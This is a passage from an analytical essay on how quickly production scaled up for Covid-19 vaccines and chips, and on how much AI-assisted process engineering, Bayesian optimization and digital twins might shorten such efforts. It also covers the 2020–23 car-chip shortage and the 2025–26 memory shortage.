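Companies also overlapped their trial phases. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that every company in the American programme that had reached phase 3 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks before moving on, where it would normally have taken about six months. At least half of the companies began testing on people before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type.

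Pfizer also developed its large-scale process while the trials ran. Its engineers went from half-litre mRNA reactions to vessels of 40 and 128 litres. But they kept the mixers that combine the mRNA and the lipids small, and ran up to eight side by side, because a mixer of a different size might have produced different particles. This took more equipment, but it presumably saved some of the learning cycles that a bigger mixer would have needed.

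### Who would have paid for a failure

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, in May 2020. It signed contracts with six companies for an initial 600 million doses, worth about $12.8 billion, according to GAO. The six vaccines were of three different types, so a single scientific problem was unlikely to make them all fail.

If each of six vaccines had a 40 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all six would fail would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent. A company with only one vaccine would face a 60 percent chance of failure. A government buying from all six can therefore afford to pay for factories early when a single company might not.

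The contracts divided the risk differently. The government paid Moderna, a small American company with its own mRNA vaccine, as it reached agreed milestones, whether or not regulators authorized the vaccine. It also promised Moderna $3 a dose on top of the basic $12.25 if authorization came by the end of January 2021. It agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose, but only after regulators had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses. Pfizer therefore had a guaranteed buyer for a successful vaccine but risked losing up to $2 billion of its own money if the vaccine failed. BioNTech had €475 million in public support from Europe.

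Some of the bets failed. By July 2021 the United States had spent more than $3 billion on vaccines that its regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), hadn't approved. CureVac, a German company outside the programme, arranged capacity to make up to a billion doses, but its trial results were disappointing and the capacity went to waste. But the pandemic was costing the world economy trillions of dollars. Economists whom Bown cites estimated that the US government should have spent more than three times as much and backed 27 vaccines.

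Production still had to ramp up despite the early spending. Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of that month, according to GAO, and Americans had received more than 250 million by the end of April.

### Halving the time per batch

In February 2021 Chaz Calitri, who ran Pfizer's Michigan plant, said the company expected to cut the time to make a batch from 110 days to an average of 60 (USA Today, *Pfizer expects to cut COVID-19 vaccine production time by close to 50%*). CHEManager's *Pfizer and BionTech Aim to Cut Vaccine Production Time* (2021) noted that engineers would normally spend years on such improvements. *How Pfizer Makes Its Covid-19 Vaccine*, by Cott, deBruyn and Corum, described a 60-day process that April, so Pfizer seems to have needed less than three months.

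Pfizer expected to make the DNA in nine or ten days instead of 16, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer to nearly halve COVID-19 vaccine production timeline, sterile injectables VP says*. Growing the bacteria took about four days and purifying the DNA about a week and a half, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A vial, a vaccine and hopes for slowing a pandemic* (2020), so most of the time saved probably came from purification.

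The faster DNA step accounts for only six or seven of the 50 days saved. The rest must have come from the later steps, the tests and the waiting in between. Each batch has to pass more than 40 tests, some of which take a fixed time. In the standard sterility test, a laboratory keeps samples in a nutrient liquid for 14 days to see whether any microbes grow. Extra staff can shorten the queue for this test but not the 14 days, which were about an eighth of a 110-day batch and are almost a quarter of a 60-day one. To save that time, a company needs a faster test that regulators will accept.

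Shortening a batch produces more doses only when the shorter step frees equipment that was holding up production. Otherwise, a company that starts ten batches a week still finishes ten a week, whether each takes 60 days or 110. If the DNA equipment was the bottleneck, for example, cutting the DNA step from 16 days to nine and a half would let that equipment handle about 1.7 times as many batches. Shorter batches also allow about six full learning cycles a year instead of three.

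### Lipids, filters and bags

Nobody had needed the vaccine's lipids in such quantities before. Pfizer signed a five-year contract with a subsidiary of Croda, a British chemical company, and BioNTech added suppliers in the European Union. Pfizer also arranged to produce some of the lipid particles itself. When special filters ran short, the company worked out how to reuse them.

Pfizer also asked the government for help. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government require suppliers to fill certain orders first. Pfizer had refused a contract with this priority in July 2020, but by December it was struggling to get about nine specialized products and accepted priority in its second contract. As with chipmaking machines, the priority orders delayed other customers. Catalent, a contractor that fills vials, had to drop a drug for thyroid eye disease to make room for vaccines. Bown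 adds that suppliers couldn't charge more for priority orders, which may have given them less reason to expand.

Many vaccine factories grow cells in large tanks lined with disposable plastic bags. In May 2021 ABEC, which makes the bags, said it could deliver in 16 to 18 weeks, but many customers were telling it they had to wait 10 to 12 months. AstraZeneca may have made its own shortages worse by choosing the same equipment for all 20 plants that produced its vaccine. Like Intel's copying, this helps keep the product consistent, but it also makes every plant depend on the same few suppliers.

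The government paid Cytiva, another supplier, $31 million in October 2020 to expand its production of bags, tanks and materials for growing cells. Bown thinks this was probably too little. A good planner could have predicted the lipid shortage from the vaccine's recipe and the number of doses on order. But American officials may not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were until December 2020, and a superhuman planner would have needed that information too.

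### Half a billion wasted doses in Baltimore

In May 2020 the US government gave Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, $628 million of work to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Baltimore plant. FDA inspectors had visited a month earlier and found that employees weren't trained for their jobs and that the plant did too little to prevent contamination. According to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the FDA told Emergent in June that it still wasn't ready for commercial production. Emergent began making commercial batches in July anyway.

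Microbes contaminated several AstraZeneca batches that autumn, and the company's specialists concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had got into a batch of its own. It blamed workers who hadn't decontaminated themselves or disposed of waste properly. The government removed AstraZeneca's vaccine from the plant and halted production from April to July. The problems continued after the restart, and in August 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported the loss of another 135 million doses.

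| What happened to the doses | Millions |
|---|---|
| Destroyed in late 2020 and early 2021 because of poor quality control | 240 |
| Expired while in quarantine | 60 |
| Made after the restart and rejected by May 2022 | 90 |
| Made after the restart and rejected by August 2022 | 135 |
| **Total** | **525** |

Democrats led the subcommittee and blamed the Trump administration for the contract, but the dose counts come from the two vaccine companies. The FDA eventually cleared about 180 million doses that Emergent had made before the shutdown.

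Better engineering would not have helped much, because inspectors and customers had already told Emergent what was wrong. An AI monitoring the plant's cameras could have caught workers carrying contamination into clean areas, but managers would still have had to act on its warnings. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, Emergent employees removed labels that marked two containers of vaccine as having a possible quality problem.

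### How much of the usual delay was necessary

Most of the time Pfizer and BioNTech saved came from not waiting for trial results, long reviews or firm orders. Much of the usual delay before a vaccine reaches mass production therefore seems to come from doing steps one after another and from reluctance to spend money on a product that may fail.

That reluctance returned once the first vaccines worked. American plants made about a billion doses by the end of 2021, compared with more than 2.5 billion in the European Union. Bown suggests that companies had little reason to build enough capacity for the whole world, because much of it would sit idle once the pandemic ended.

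The eleven months also leave out years of earlier work. Pfizer and BioNTech had been developing an mRNA flu vaccine together since 2018. All six companies in Operation Warp Speed told GAO that experience with their type of vaccine had helped with steps they would normally repeat for each new vaccine. A company starting with an unfamiliar technology couldn't have moved as fast, however much money it had.

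Vaccines are also unusually easy to make in existing buildings because each dose is so small. An adult dose of the Pfizer vaccine contains 30 micrograms of mRNA, so 3 billion doses need only about 90 kilograms of it. The same number of cars or robots would need many millions or even billions of tonnes of material and far more factory space.

Superhuman engineers could make early production less wasteful by predicting which vaccines would fail. CureVac's partners could then have prepared their plants for a vaccine that worked. But an estimate of the time AI could save should start from the eleven months people took in 2020 rather than the usual 10 to 15 years, because governments can already remove much of the difference by paying early.

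## Tuning a process with fewer experiments: engineers against algorithms

The car, chip and vaccine cases show how quickly people scaled up production, but they don't measure how much time better engineers would have saved. In the earlier 42-month example, superhuman engineering saved the most time by halving the number of learning cycles, but that halving was only an assumption. Lam Research, an American company that makes etching machines for chip factories, tested something close to it by running a contest between process engineers and algorithms. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023) reported that the algorithms usually lost when they worked alone, but that the cost fell by half when an engineer began the search and an algorithm finished it.

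The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. Language models now have that kind of knowledge, so the contest is best treated as a 2023 baseline.

### The Lam Research contest

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Players chose 11 settings, such as the pressure, gas flows and wafer temperature, and the hole had to meet six targets. About 0.003 percent of random recipes produced a hole that met all six.

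Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator because experiments on real wafers cost more than $1,000 each, and variation in the wafers and machines would have made the comparison less precise. They charged players $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch of recipes.

Six process engineers took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They submitted four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings. All of them improved quickly at first, then slowed as they tried to meet the last targets while still meeting the others. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best engineer met the targets for $105,000.

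The algorithms used Bayesian optimization. After each experiment, the program updates a statistical model that predicts the result of every untried recipe, with a margin of uncertainty. It then picks a recipe whose predicted result is good or whose result is very uncertain. Three such programs made 100 attempts each. Every attempt began with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $33,000, and then tested one recipe at a time.

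| Who chose the recipes | Cost to reach the target | Attempts that beat the best engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 | – |
| Algorithm alone | usually more than $105,000 | under 1%, 2% and 11% for the three programs |
| Engineer, with an early handover | usually more than $105,000 | 20%, 43% and 42% |
| Engineer, with the best-timed handover to the best program | $52,000 (median) | more than half |

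Kanarik and colleagues let one of the unaided attempts run on past $105,000, and it needed $739,000.

In the joint attempts, the best engineer gave the program the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. The narrower range was valuable by itself. Kanarik and colleagues estimated that random guessing within it would have beaten the engineer 13 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best program did when searching the full range. Handing over to the program too late wasted money, because the engineer's later recipes cost as much as the earlier ones but gave it little new information.

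The contest compared costs, but scale-up depends on time. At four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for 21 rounds of experiments. If the engineer spent $20,000 on four such rounds before handing over to the program, the remaining $32,000 of a $52,000 total would pay for 16 rounds of one recipe each, making 20 rounds in all. That would halve the cost but save only one round. A program that chose several good recipes per round would save more time.

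The evidence is also thin. Each engineer played only once, so the winner may have been lucky, and the engineers saw pictures of the hole that the programs couldn't use. In a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the Lam team acknowledged that its virtual etching process could not predict results precisely.

Kanarik and colleagues expected algorithms to do relatively better when a process only needs retuning, for example after a move to another machine. That would help with copied factories, where engineers already have a recipe that nearly works. The researchers also warned that engineers might struggle to accept unexplained recipes that change many settings at once, and might step in and raise the cost.

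### Language models as the first engineer

A language model could use the literature on etching to do the engineer's part of the search. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) tests this arrangement in materials research. A language model summarizes what chemists have published about a material and suggests the first experiments, and Bayesian optimization then takes over. The earlier results it cites are mixed. In one study, the benefit depended on training the model in the relevant field. In another, language models behaved much the same after researchers shuffled the experimental results, so the models can't have been learning much from those results.

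Lam's engineer had no further role after the handover, but a language model may still be useful after that point. On three mathematical test problems in *LLINBO* (2025), Bayesian optimization did better when a language model chose the starting points, and better still when the language model kept making suggestions and the statistical model checked them.

Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, tried a different method on the six targets from Lam's contest. Their program met them after five trials. In the 2023 contest, a senior engineer needed 84, and an engineer and algorithm together needed at least 20. But the program had first been trained on an emulator, a neural network built to imitate the etching machine, and the five trials don't include that training or the data behind it. The "machine"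 was itself a simulation. The result mainly shows how much a good emulator helps a company that already has one.

Language models can also make changes that ordinary optimization can't. When light prints a chip's pattern, the shapes blur, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to compensate. They write general settings for this and add special rules for places that still print badly. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the manuals, tools for inspecting the layout, and a file of lessons that the model updated after every trial. The model could run commercial lithography software ten times for each of 20 small layouts.

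| Method | Average of the worst printing error in each layout |
|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 20.2 nm |
| Bayesian optimization | 19.8 nm |
| The same language model in a basic setup | 18.4 nm |
| VPEvolve | 10.5 nm |

Bayesian optimization could only adjust settings chosen in advance, whereas the language model could write a new rule for a trouble spot, as an engineer would. Li and colleagues simulated the printing and didn't compare the language model with human engineers.

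A language model may also stop experimenting too early. In atomic layer deposition, a machine builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Longer doses add more material until the whole surface has reacted, and engineers look for the shortest doses that nearly reach this limit. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on this task with a simulated machine. The models reported success in all but one of 200 runs, usually after 5 to 26 experiments. But when GPT-5 started a slow process with doses that were far too short, its final doses gave on average only 86 percent of the possible growth per cycle, compared with 99 percent when it started with longer doses. A factory would need to check such a result independently before relying on it.

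Self-driving laboratories combine this kind of software with robots that run the experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed published results and found that the software typically reached a goal six times as fast as a reference strategy, with larger gains when there were more settings to tune. Those results don't show that it was six times as fast as a good engineer. Lam's best program was also far better than random search, but it lost to the engineer in 89 percent of its attempts.

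### Evidence from AI research

The best comparison of current AI with human experts at choosing experiments comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The contestants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote all the code, so a contestant couldn't win by programming better. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor and ran one experiment at a time.

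Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computing time, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, scored 0.07 on the same scale. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If a factory's engineers needed eight learning cycles, an AI that was 2.3 times as efficient would need three and a half, or four in practice, which is the halving assumed in the 42-month example. But AI research is unusually well suited to experimentation, because researchers can usually score a result within minutes and know exactly what they are trying to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54,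 although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. Factory engineers often face the same difficulty, since a measurement halfway through the process may not predict whether the finished product works.

The models also had a weakness that would matter in a factory. The strongest human contestants first measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On a chip line where a wafer takes three months, a team that mistook random variation for an improvement could lose a whole learning cycle before it noticed.

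### Digital twins and their first measurements

An AI that could accurately predict the results of experiments would need to run fewer of them, whatever method it used to choose them. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers update with real measurements to match a particular machine or factory. Virtual commissioning uses a similar model to debug a production line's controls, but a model used to tune a process must also represent the chemistry and physics accurately.

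*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much real measurements matter when simulating a process that cuts deep trenches in silicon. With its default values, the simulator got the depth wrong by more than 80 percent. The researchers then fitted eight of its internal values to cross-section photographs of about a dozen real trenches for each of two recipes. On trenches left out of the fitting, the average error in depth fell to 2.5 percent for one recipe and 0.8 percent for the other.

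That is a large improvement from very little data, but it applies only within each recipe. Jia and colleagues fitted their two recipes separately. The held-out trenches differed in width and number of etching cycles, while the gases and power stayed the same. An engineer looking for a better recipe would have to change the gases and power too.

The simulator was also less useful for predicting the angle of the trench walls. Its average error was about 0.8 degrees, but all the real walls were within about 2 degrees of vertical, so guessing "vertical" every time might have worked about as well.

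Virtual metrology has the narrower purpose of estimating the result of a process step from the machine's own sensors, such as those that record light from the plasma. According to *Development of Virtual Metrology Using Plasma Information Variables*, direct measurement takes a long time and slows production. An estimate for every wafer could therefore shorten the learning cycle and reveal a drifting machine sooner. The model still has to be trained on direct measurements, and engineers have to recheck it when the process changes.

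### What a simulation leaves out

The steps of a process can affect one another in ways that nobody has modelled. A chip process with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of steps, and a residue from step 50 might cause a fault only when it meets the chemicals in step 350. Engineers could model each step very well and still miss this interaction. Most pairs don't matter, and a superhuman engineer could rule out many of them from basic chemistry, but somebody would have to run the whole process to find the pairs that do.

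Other faults are too rare to show up in a small trial. If a fault affects one unit in 10,000, a pilot run of 300 units has a 3 percent chance of containing at least one example. The factory would have to make about 30,000 units for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Once the first faulty unit appears, a superhuman engineer might find the cause from that one example, where people would need 20. Making more units also changes the process, because deposits build up inside machines and parts wear out.

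A model also can't learn from a signal that no sensor records. A digital twin based on Fogbank's old records, for example, would probably have left out the impurity. An AI could ask for more sensors and keep samples of every batch for later testing, but it would have to choose what to measure before it knew which variables mattered.

Kanarik and colleagues think that engineers will always need some new data close to the target. A rough model is enough to show which way to go when a recipe is far from the target, but closer in, small interactions between the settings determine whether it passes, and measurements from elsewhere are little help in predicting them. Better models can shorten this last stage, but the 2023 contest gives no reason to think they can remove it.

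### Buying speed with more pilot lines

A company can also save time by running more experiments at once. Suppose a coating cracks if the oven is too hot, and the lowest temperature that cracks it could be any of 1,024 settings. With one pilot line, engineers test the middle setting and use the result to rule out half of the range. They need ten such rounds to find the temperature, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

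With 31 lines, they can test 31 evenly spaced settings at once. These divide the range into 32 parts, and the results show which part contains the threshold. A second round divides that part into 32 single settings, so two rounds and 62 tests are enough. The table assumes each round takes three months.

| Pilot lines | Rounds | Tests | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
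| 31 | 2 | 62 | 6 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 3 |

The first two extra lines save 15 months, the next 28 save another nine, and the last 992 save only three. Similarly, Jaffe and Sherburn point out that in computing, a longer run gives researchers more chances to learn from their results, while more processors only let them try more things in each round.

Extra lines help more when the questions are unrelated. Ten teams with ten lines can work on ten separate faults in about the time one team needs for one. Extra lines also help when results are noisy, because engineers can repeat the same test on several of them. They help much less when engineers can't find one fault until they have fixed the one before it, as can happen in a chip fab.

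The lines also have to match. If one oven runs 5 degrees hotter than its display shows, its result will be recorded at the wrong temperature, and engineers may spend the next round searching the wrong part of the range. Ordering and commissioning the extra machines may also take longer than the rounds they save. A company can often avoid this delay by duplicating only the step it wants to study. In the coating example, it might need 31 small ovens rather than 31 complete lines.

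Better prediction can replace some of this equipment. If a simulator narrowed the threshold to one of 32 settings before the first test, a single line would need five rounds instead of ten, which would save as much time as building two more lines. With the same simulator and 31 lines, the engineers would need only one round.

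## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

A factory with a well-tuned process still stops if a supplier runs out of parts. From late 2020 until mid-2023, carmakers around the world couldn't get enough chips, many of them cheap and based on old technology. One missing chip could hold up a car worth tens of thousands of dollars. Buyers were desperate, which makes the shortage a good test of how quickly a supply chain can respond. Existing fabs raised their output within months, but demand for other electronics fell before most of the new fabs opened.

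### From cancelled orders to missing cars

Carmakers cut their chip orders sharply when the pandemic began in early 2020, according to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022). Chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics, which people were buying to work and study at home. Car sales then recovered faster than carmakers had expected, and by July American car plants were back at their 2019 output. New chip orders took three to four months to fill, according to ITIF's *Short-term chip shortages don't merit government intervention* (2021), and in November American car output began to fall again.

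Chipmakers had little spare capacity. Fabs ran at more than 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). Running existing machines harder is the fastest way to make more chips, but a fab that goes from 80 to 95 percent of capacity makes only about 19 percent more, and after that it needs more machines. Disruptions such as a winter storm in Texas and a fire at an important car-chip supplier in Japan cut supply further.

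More than 150 companies answered the department's survey. Median demand for the chips buyers singled out was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. The median stock of the chips buyers had most trouble getting fell from 40 days' supply to less than five, so a two-week closure at an overseas fab could stop an American factory.

Susquehanna, an American financial firm, tracks the average lead time for all chips. Before the pandemic, the average was 10 to 15 weeks, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023). The other lead times in the table come from fDi Intelligence, Bloomberg's *Chip Lead Times Stretch to 16 Weeks Indicating More Supply Angst* (2021), King's *Chip Delivery Time Surpasses 20 Weeks in No Sign Shortage Easing* (2021), and SemiMedia's *Bloomberg* (2022).

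| Month | Average lead time in weeks | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 13.6 | Car plants are making far fewer cars than in 2019 |
| March 2021 | 16 | American car output is below 2019 levels again |
| July 2021 | 20.2 | The worst quarter for carmakers begins |
| December 2021 | 25.8 | Fabs are still running at over 90 percent of capacity |
| May 2022 | 27.1 | Lead times peak |
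| October 2022 | 25.5 | Demand for consumer electronics is falling |
| December 2022 | about 24 | Much of the new capacity has yet to open |

Susquehanna changed its method around the end of 2021, so part of the jump between July and December may not be real.

S&P Global Mobility, which forecasts car production, estimates that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million cars in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023, or 13 million in total. It compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. For 2021, the U.S. Department of Commerce puts the loss at nearly 8 million cars, while The Truth About Cars' *Chip Shortage Lambasts Europe, Supply Chains Confront New Problems* (2022) reports 10.5 million.

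Chipmakers responded by increasing investment, which their trade association expected to reach almost $150 billion in 2021. It had never exceeded $115 billion in a year before. But in late 2022 Christopher Rolland, an analyst at Susquehanna, told fDi Intelligence that this spending had done little to shorten lead times, because much of the new capacity would not open until 2023 or later. Lead times were falling mostly because demand had fallen, and some people in the industry were already worried about having too many fabs.

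### Why orders grew faster than use

Suppose a carmaker uses 100 chips a week and keeps 400 in stock, enough for four weeks. Sales rise by 10 percent, so the carmaker uses 110 a week and wants a stock of 440. It ends the week with 290 chips and orders 150. Its parts supplier also keeps four weeks' stock and assumes that orders will stay at 150, so it wants 600 chips. It has 250 left after filling the order and orders 350 from the chipmaker. The 10 percent rise in car sales has raised orders to the chipmaker by 250 percent, from 100 to 350. A week later the carmaker orders only 110, and the supplier has so many chips that it orders none.

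Longer lead times worsen what supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect, in which orders to suppliers swing more than actual demand does. A buyer that needs 100 chips a week must have about 1,400 on order when delivery takes 14 weeks, and 2,700 when it takes 27. If the wait grows from 14 weeks to 27, the buyer has to order an extra 1,300 chips even though it is using no more than before.

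Buyers also ordered more than they needed. If a chipmaker fills only half of each order, a company that needs 1,000 chips can get them by ordering 2,000, at least until its rivals do the same. Infineon (2022), a German maker of car chips, said in a conference talk that customers hid their true demand from competitors and gave suppliers an inflated figure to make sure they got enough. According to Verdict, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, noticed that customers were receiving more chips than they sold in finished products and concluded that somebody was stockpiling them. TSMC redirected chips to the customers that really needed them.

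Companies could stockpile chips and still have to stop their factories, because a car needs hundreds of different ones.

### Old chips and slow substitutes

The scarcest chips were mostly old types. Those that buyers named in the Commerce Department's survey included microcontrollers, which are small processors that control parts such as windows and brakes. They were made with 40 to 250 nm processes, while the most advanced fabs were already making 5 nm chips. About 95 percent of the chips in an average petrol or diesel car are older types, according to an estimate that the Chicago Fed cites. Capacity for those was growing by 2 percent a year, compared with more than 10 percent for chips in general. At 2 percent a year, capacity would take eight years to meet a 17 percent rise in demand.

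Chipmakers had good reasons not to invest in older types of chips. A new fab can cost more than $10 billion, which is hard to earn back from chips that sell cheaply. The car industry accounted for only about 8.6 percent of the chip market in 2021, so it had little influence over what most chipmakers built. In 2022 the US government set aside $52 billion to encourage chipmaking, but only $2 billion was for older technology. When S&P Global Mobility declared the shortage mostly over in mid-2023, it still considered the lack of capacity for older chips unresolved.

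Switching to a different chip was slow too. A car chip may have to work at temperatures from -40 to 150 degrees Celsius and survive years of vibration, dirt and chemicals. Qualifying a new supplier can take months, and carmakers have to do it separately for each product and each factory that makes it.

### Tesla's new firmware

Tesla switched chips faster than most carmakers. When it couldn't get enough of its usual microcontrollers, it bought other kinds and rewrote the firmware, the software that runs directly on them. In mid-2021 it told shareholders that its engineers were working on 19 new versions of its controllers, and Musk told investors that the engineers had written new firmware within weeks. Many other carmakers bought complete control units from suppliers, so they depended on those suppliers to switch.

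Tesla delivered about 936,000 cars in 2021, 87 percent more than in 2020. Much of that increase came from growth at its Shanghai plant. Even so, Musk said in July 2021 that chip supply was limiting output.

Tesla's new firmware had only a small effect on world car output. Carmakers lost roughly one in nine of the cars they had planned to build in 2021. If the firmware saved Tesla from losing the same share of its planned output, it saved a little over 100,000 cars, or about 1 percent of the total loss. Most fabs were nearly full, so some of the chips Tesla switched to might otherwise have gone to another company. Substitution increases world output only when the substitute comes from a production line with spare capacity.

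Other carmakers put their scarce chips into their most profitable models, according to S&P Global Mobility. This didn't produce any more cars, but with fewer for sale, they could charge more, and some earned higher profits than before.

Superhuman engineers could write new firmware for every carmaker in days and redesign circuit boards around whatever chips were available. Heat and vibration tests would then account for most of the remaining time. A carmaker can avoid that wait by qualifying several alternative chips before a shortage starts, as some had begun to do by 2022. If engineering cost less, carmakers could afford to do this for many more parts.

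### How many cars better information could have saved

TSMC made more than 60 percent of the world's car microcontrollers, so its plans for 2021 give a rough estimate of how much the early cancellations mattered. It intended to make 60 percent more car microcontrollers than in 2020 and 30 percent more than in 2019, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Its 2020 output must therefore have been about 81 percent of the 2019 level (1.3 ÷ 1.6).

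If all suppliers cut output by the same share, carmakers would have had an extra 19 percent of a year's chip supply had they kept their orders steady in 2020. The industry built about 88 million cars in 2019, so the extra chips would have been enough for almost 17 million cars of 2019 design. But the number of chips in an average car doubled between 2017 and 2021, which implies about 40 percent more per car in 2021 than in 2019. The extra chips would therefore have been enough for about 12 million cars of 2021 design, more than the 9.5 million the industry lost that year.

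That is an upper limit, because other types of chip were also scarce and carmakers would have needed the right mix in stock. A reasonable guess is that better information could have saved between a third and two-thirds of the cars lost in 2021, or about 3 to 6 million. But fabs were already busy by the second quarter of 2020, so many of the extra car chips would have displaced chips for laptops and games consoles. The net benefit to the world would have come mainly from less stockpiling.

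The 3.5 million cars lost after 2021 are harder to blame on the cancellations, because carmakers had been trying to buy more chips for over a year by then. Faster redesign might have saved some of them by switching cars to newer types of chip, which chipmakers were adding capacity to make. Building the rest would probably have required new production lines for older chips.

Forecasters misjudged the shortage even when it was well under way. In July 2021, the Cleveland Fed's *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* suggested that the effects on car prices would fade within six to nine months, but the shortage cut production by another 3 million cars in 2022. In October 2022, most forecasters followed by the Chicago Fed didn't expect a more normal supply until late 2024, over a year after the worst had passed.

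### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Another shortage began in 2025, this time of memory chips, which hold the data a processor is working on. The standard type is DRAM. *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI server needs eight to ten times as much DRAM as an ordinary server, as well as high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Both types use the same limited supply of wafers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the three largest makers, moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory because it earned more, so less was left for phones and PCs.

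The contract price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). Even customers with contracts couldn't get all the chips they wanted. Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products, had to buy more on the open market at 30 to 50 percent above the contract price. The head of Micron's Japanese business said that customers were getting about half of what they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). The true shortfall may be smaller, since buyers who expect to get half of what they ask for have a reason to ask for twice what they need.

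Chipmakers are expanding, but most of the new fabs won't produce in volume until late 2027 or 2028. SK hynix expects to open a new clean room in early 2027, and Micron plans to start moving machines into a new Hiroshima fab in the second half of 2028. South Korea's president announced a $576 billion investment drive in June 2026, led by Samsung and SK hynix, according to The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market*.

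Forecasts of when the shortage will ease differ by several years. Other sources for the table are Chiang (2026, *Sigmaintell*), Morales (2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*), Chen (2026, *Samsung*), and Ganglani (2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

| Forecaster | Sells memory? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmaintell | No | The gap narrows significantly in 2027 |
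| TrendForce | No | Prices stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028 |
| IDC | No | No relief until 2028 |
| Team Group | Yes | Supply meets demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Samsung | Yes | Worse in 2027, lasting through 2028 |
| SK hynix | Yes | The shortage lasts until 2030 |

Memory companies tend to expect a longer shortage than the research firms do. They know their own building plans best, but they also benefit if worried customers sign long contracts.

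Low profits slowed investment in older types of car chips, but they can't explain the delay in expanding memory supply. SK hynix's operating profit was 76 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. High profits can lead a company to start building a fab, but they don't make it open much sooner. In the meantime, some PCs and phones come with less memory, and IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 16.7 percent in 2026.

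### Why suppliers build too little

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, told Roytburg that memory makers had repeated the same cycle for 60 years. They all add capacity when prices are high, the new fabs open at about the same time, and prices crash. About three years ago, when memory was unprofitable, Shih spoke to an executive who was waiting for the right moment to start a fab. Shih now thinks the executive should have started it then.

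Companies in other industries have also learned to be cautious about expanding. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean describe in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) how gas turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s because they expected electricity demand to soar. Demand collapsed, and the unused capacity nearly bankrupted them. Such factories take decades to pay off, so a few years of high demand from AI companies may not justify building one.

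SK hynix has been cautious with its record income. It took in about 236 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026 and expects to invest between 40 and 50 trillion won over the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in another chipmaker. Besides being cautious, SK hynix has few places to put more machines until its new clean room opens. Its shares lost about half their value between the middle of the year and late October, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow.

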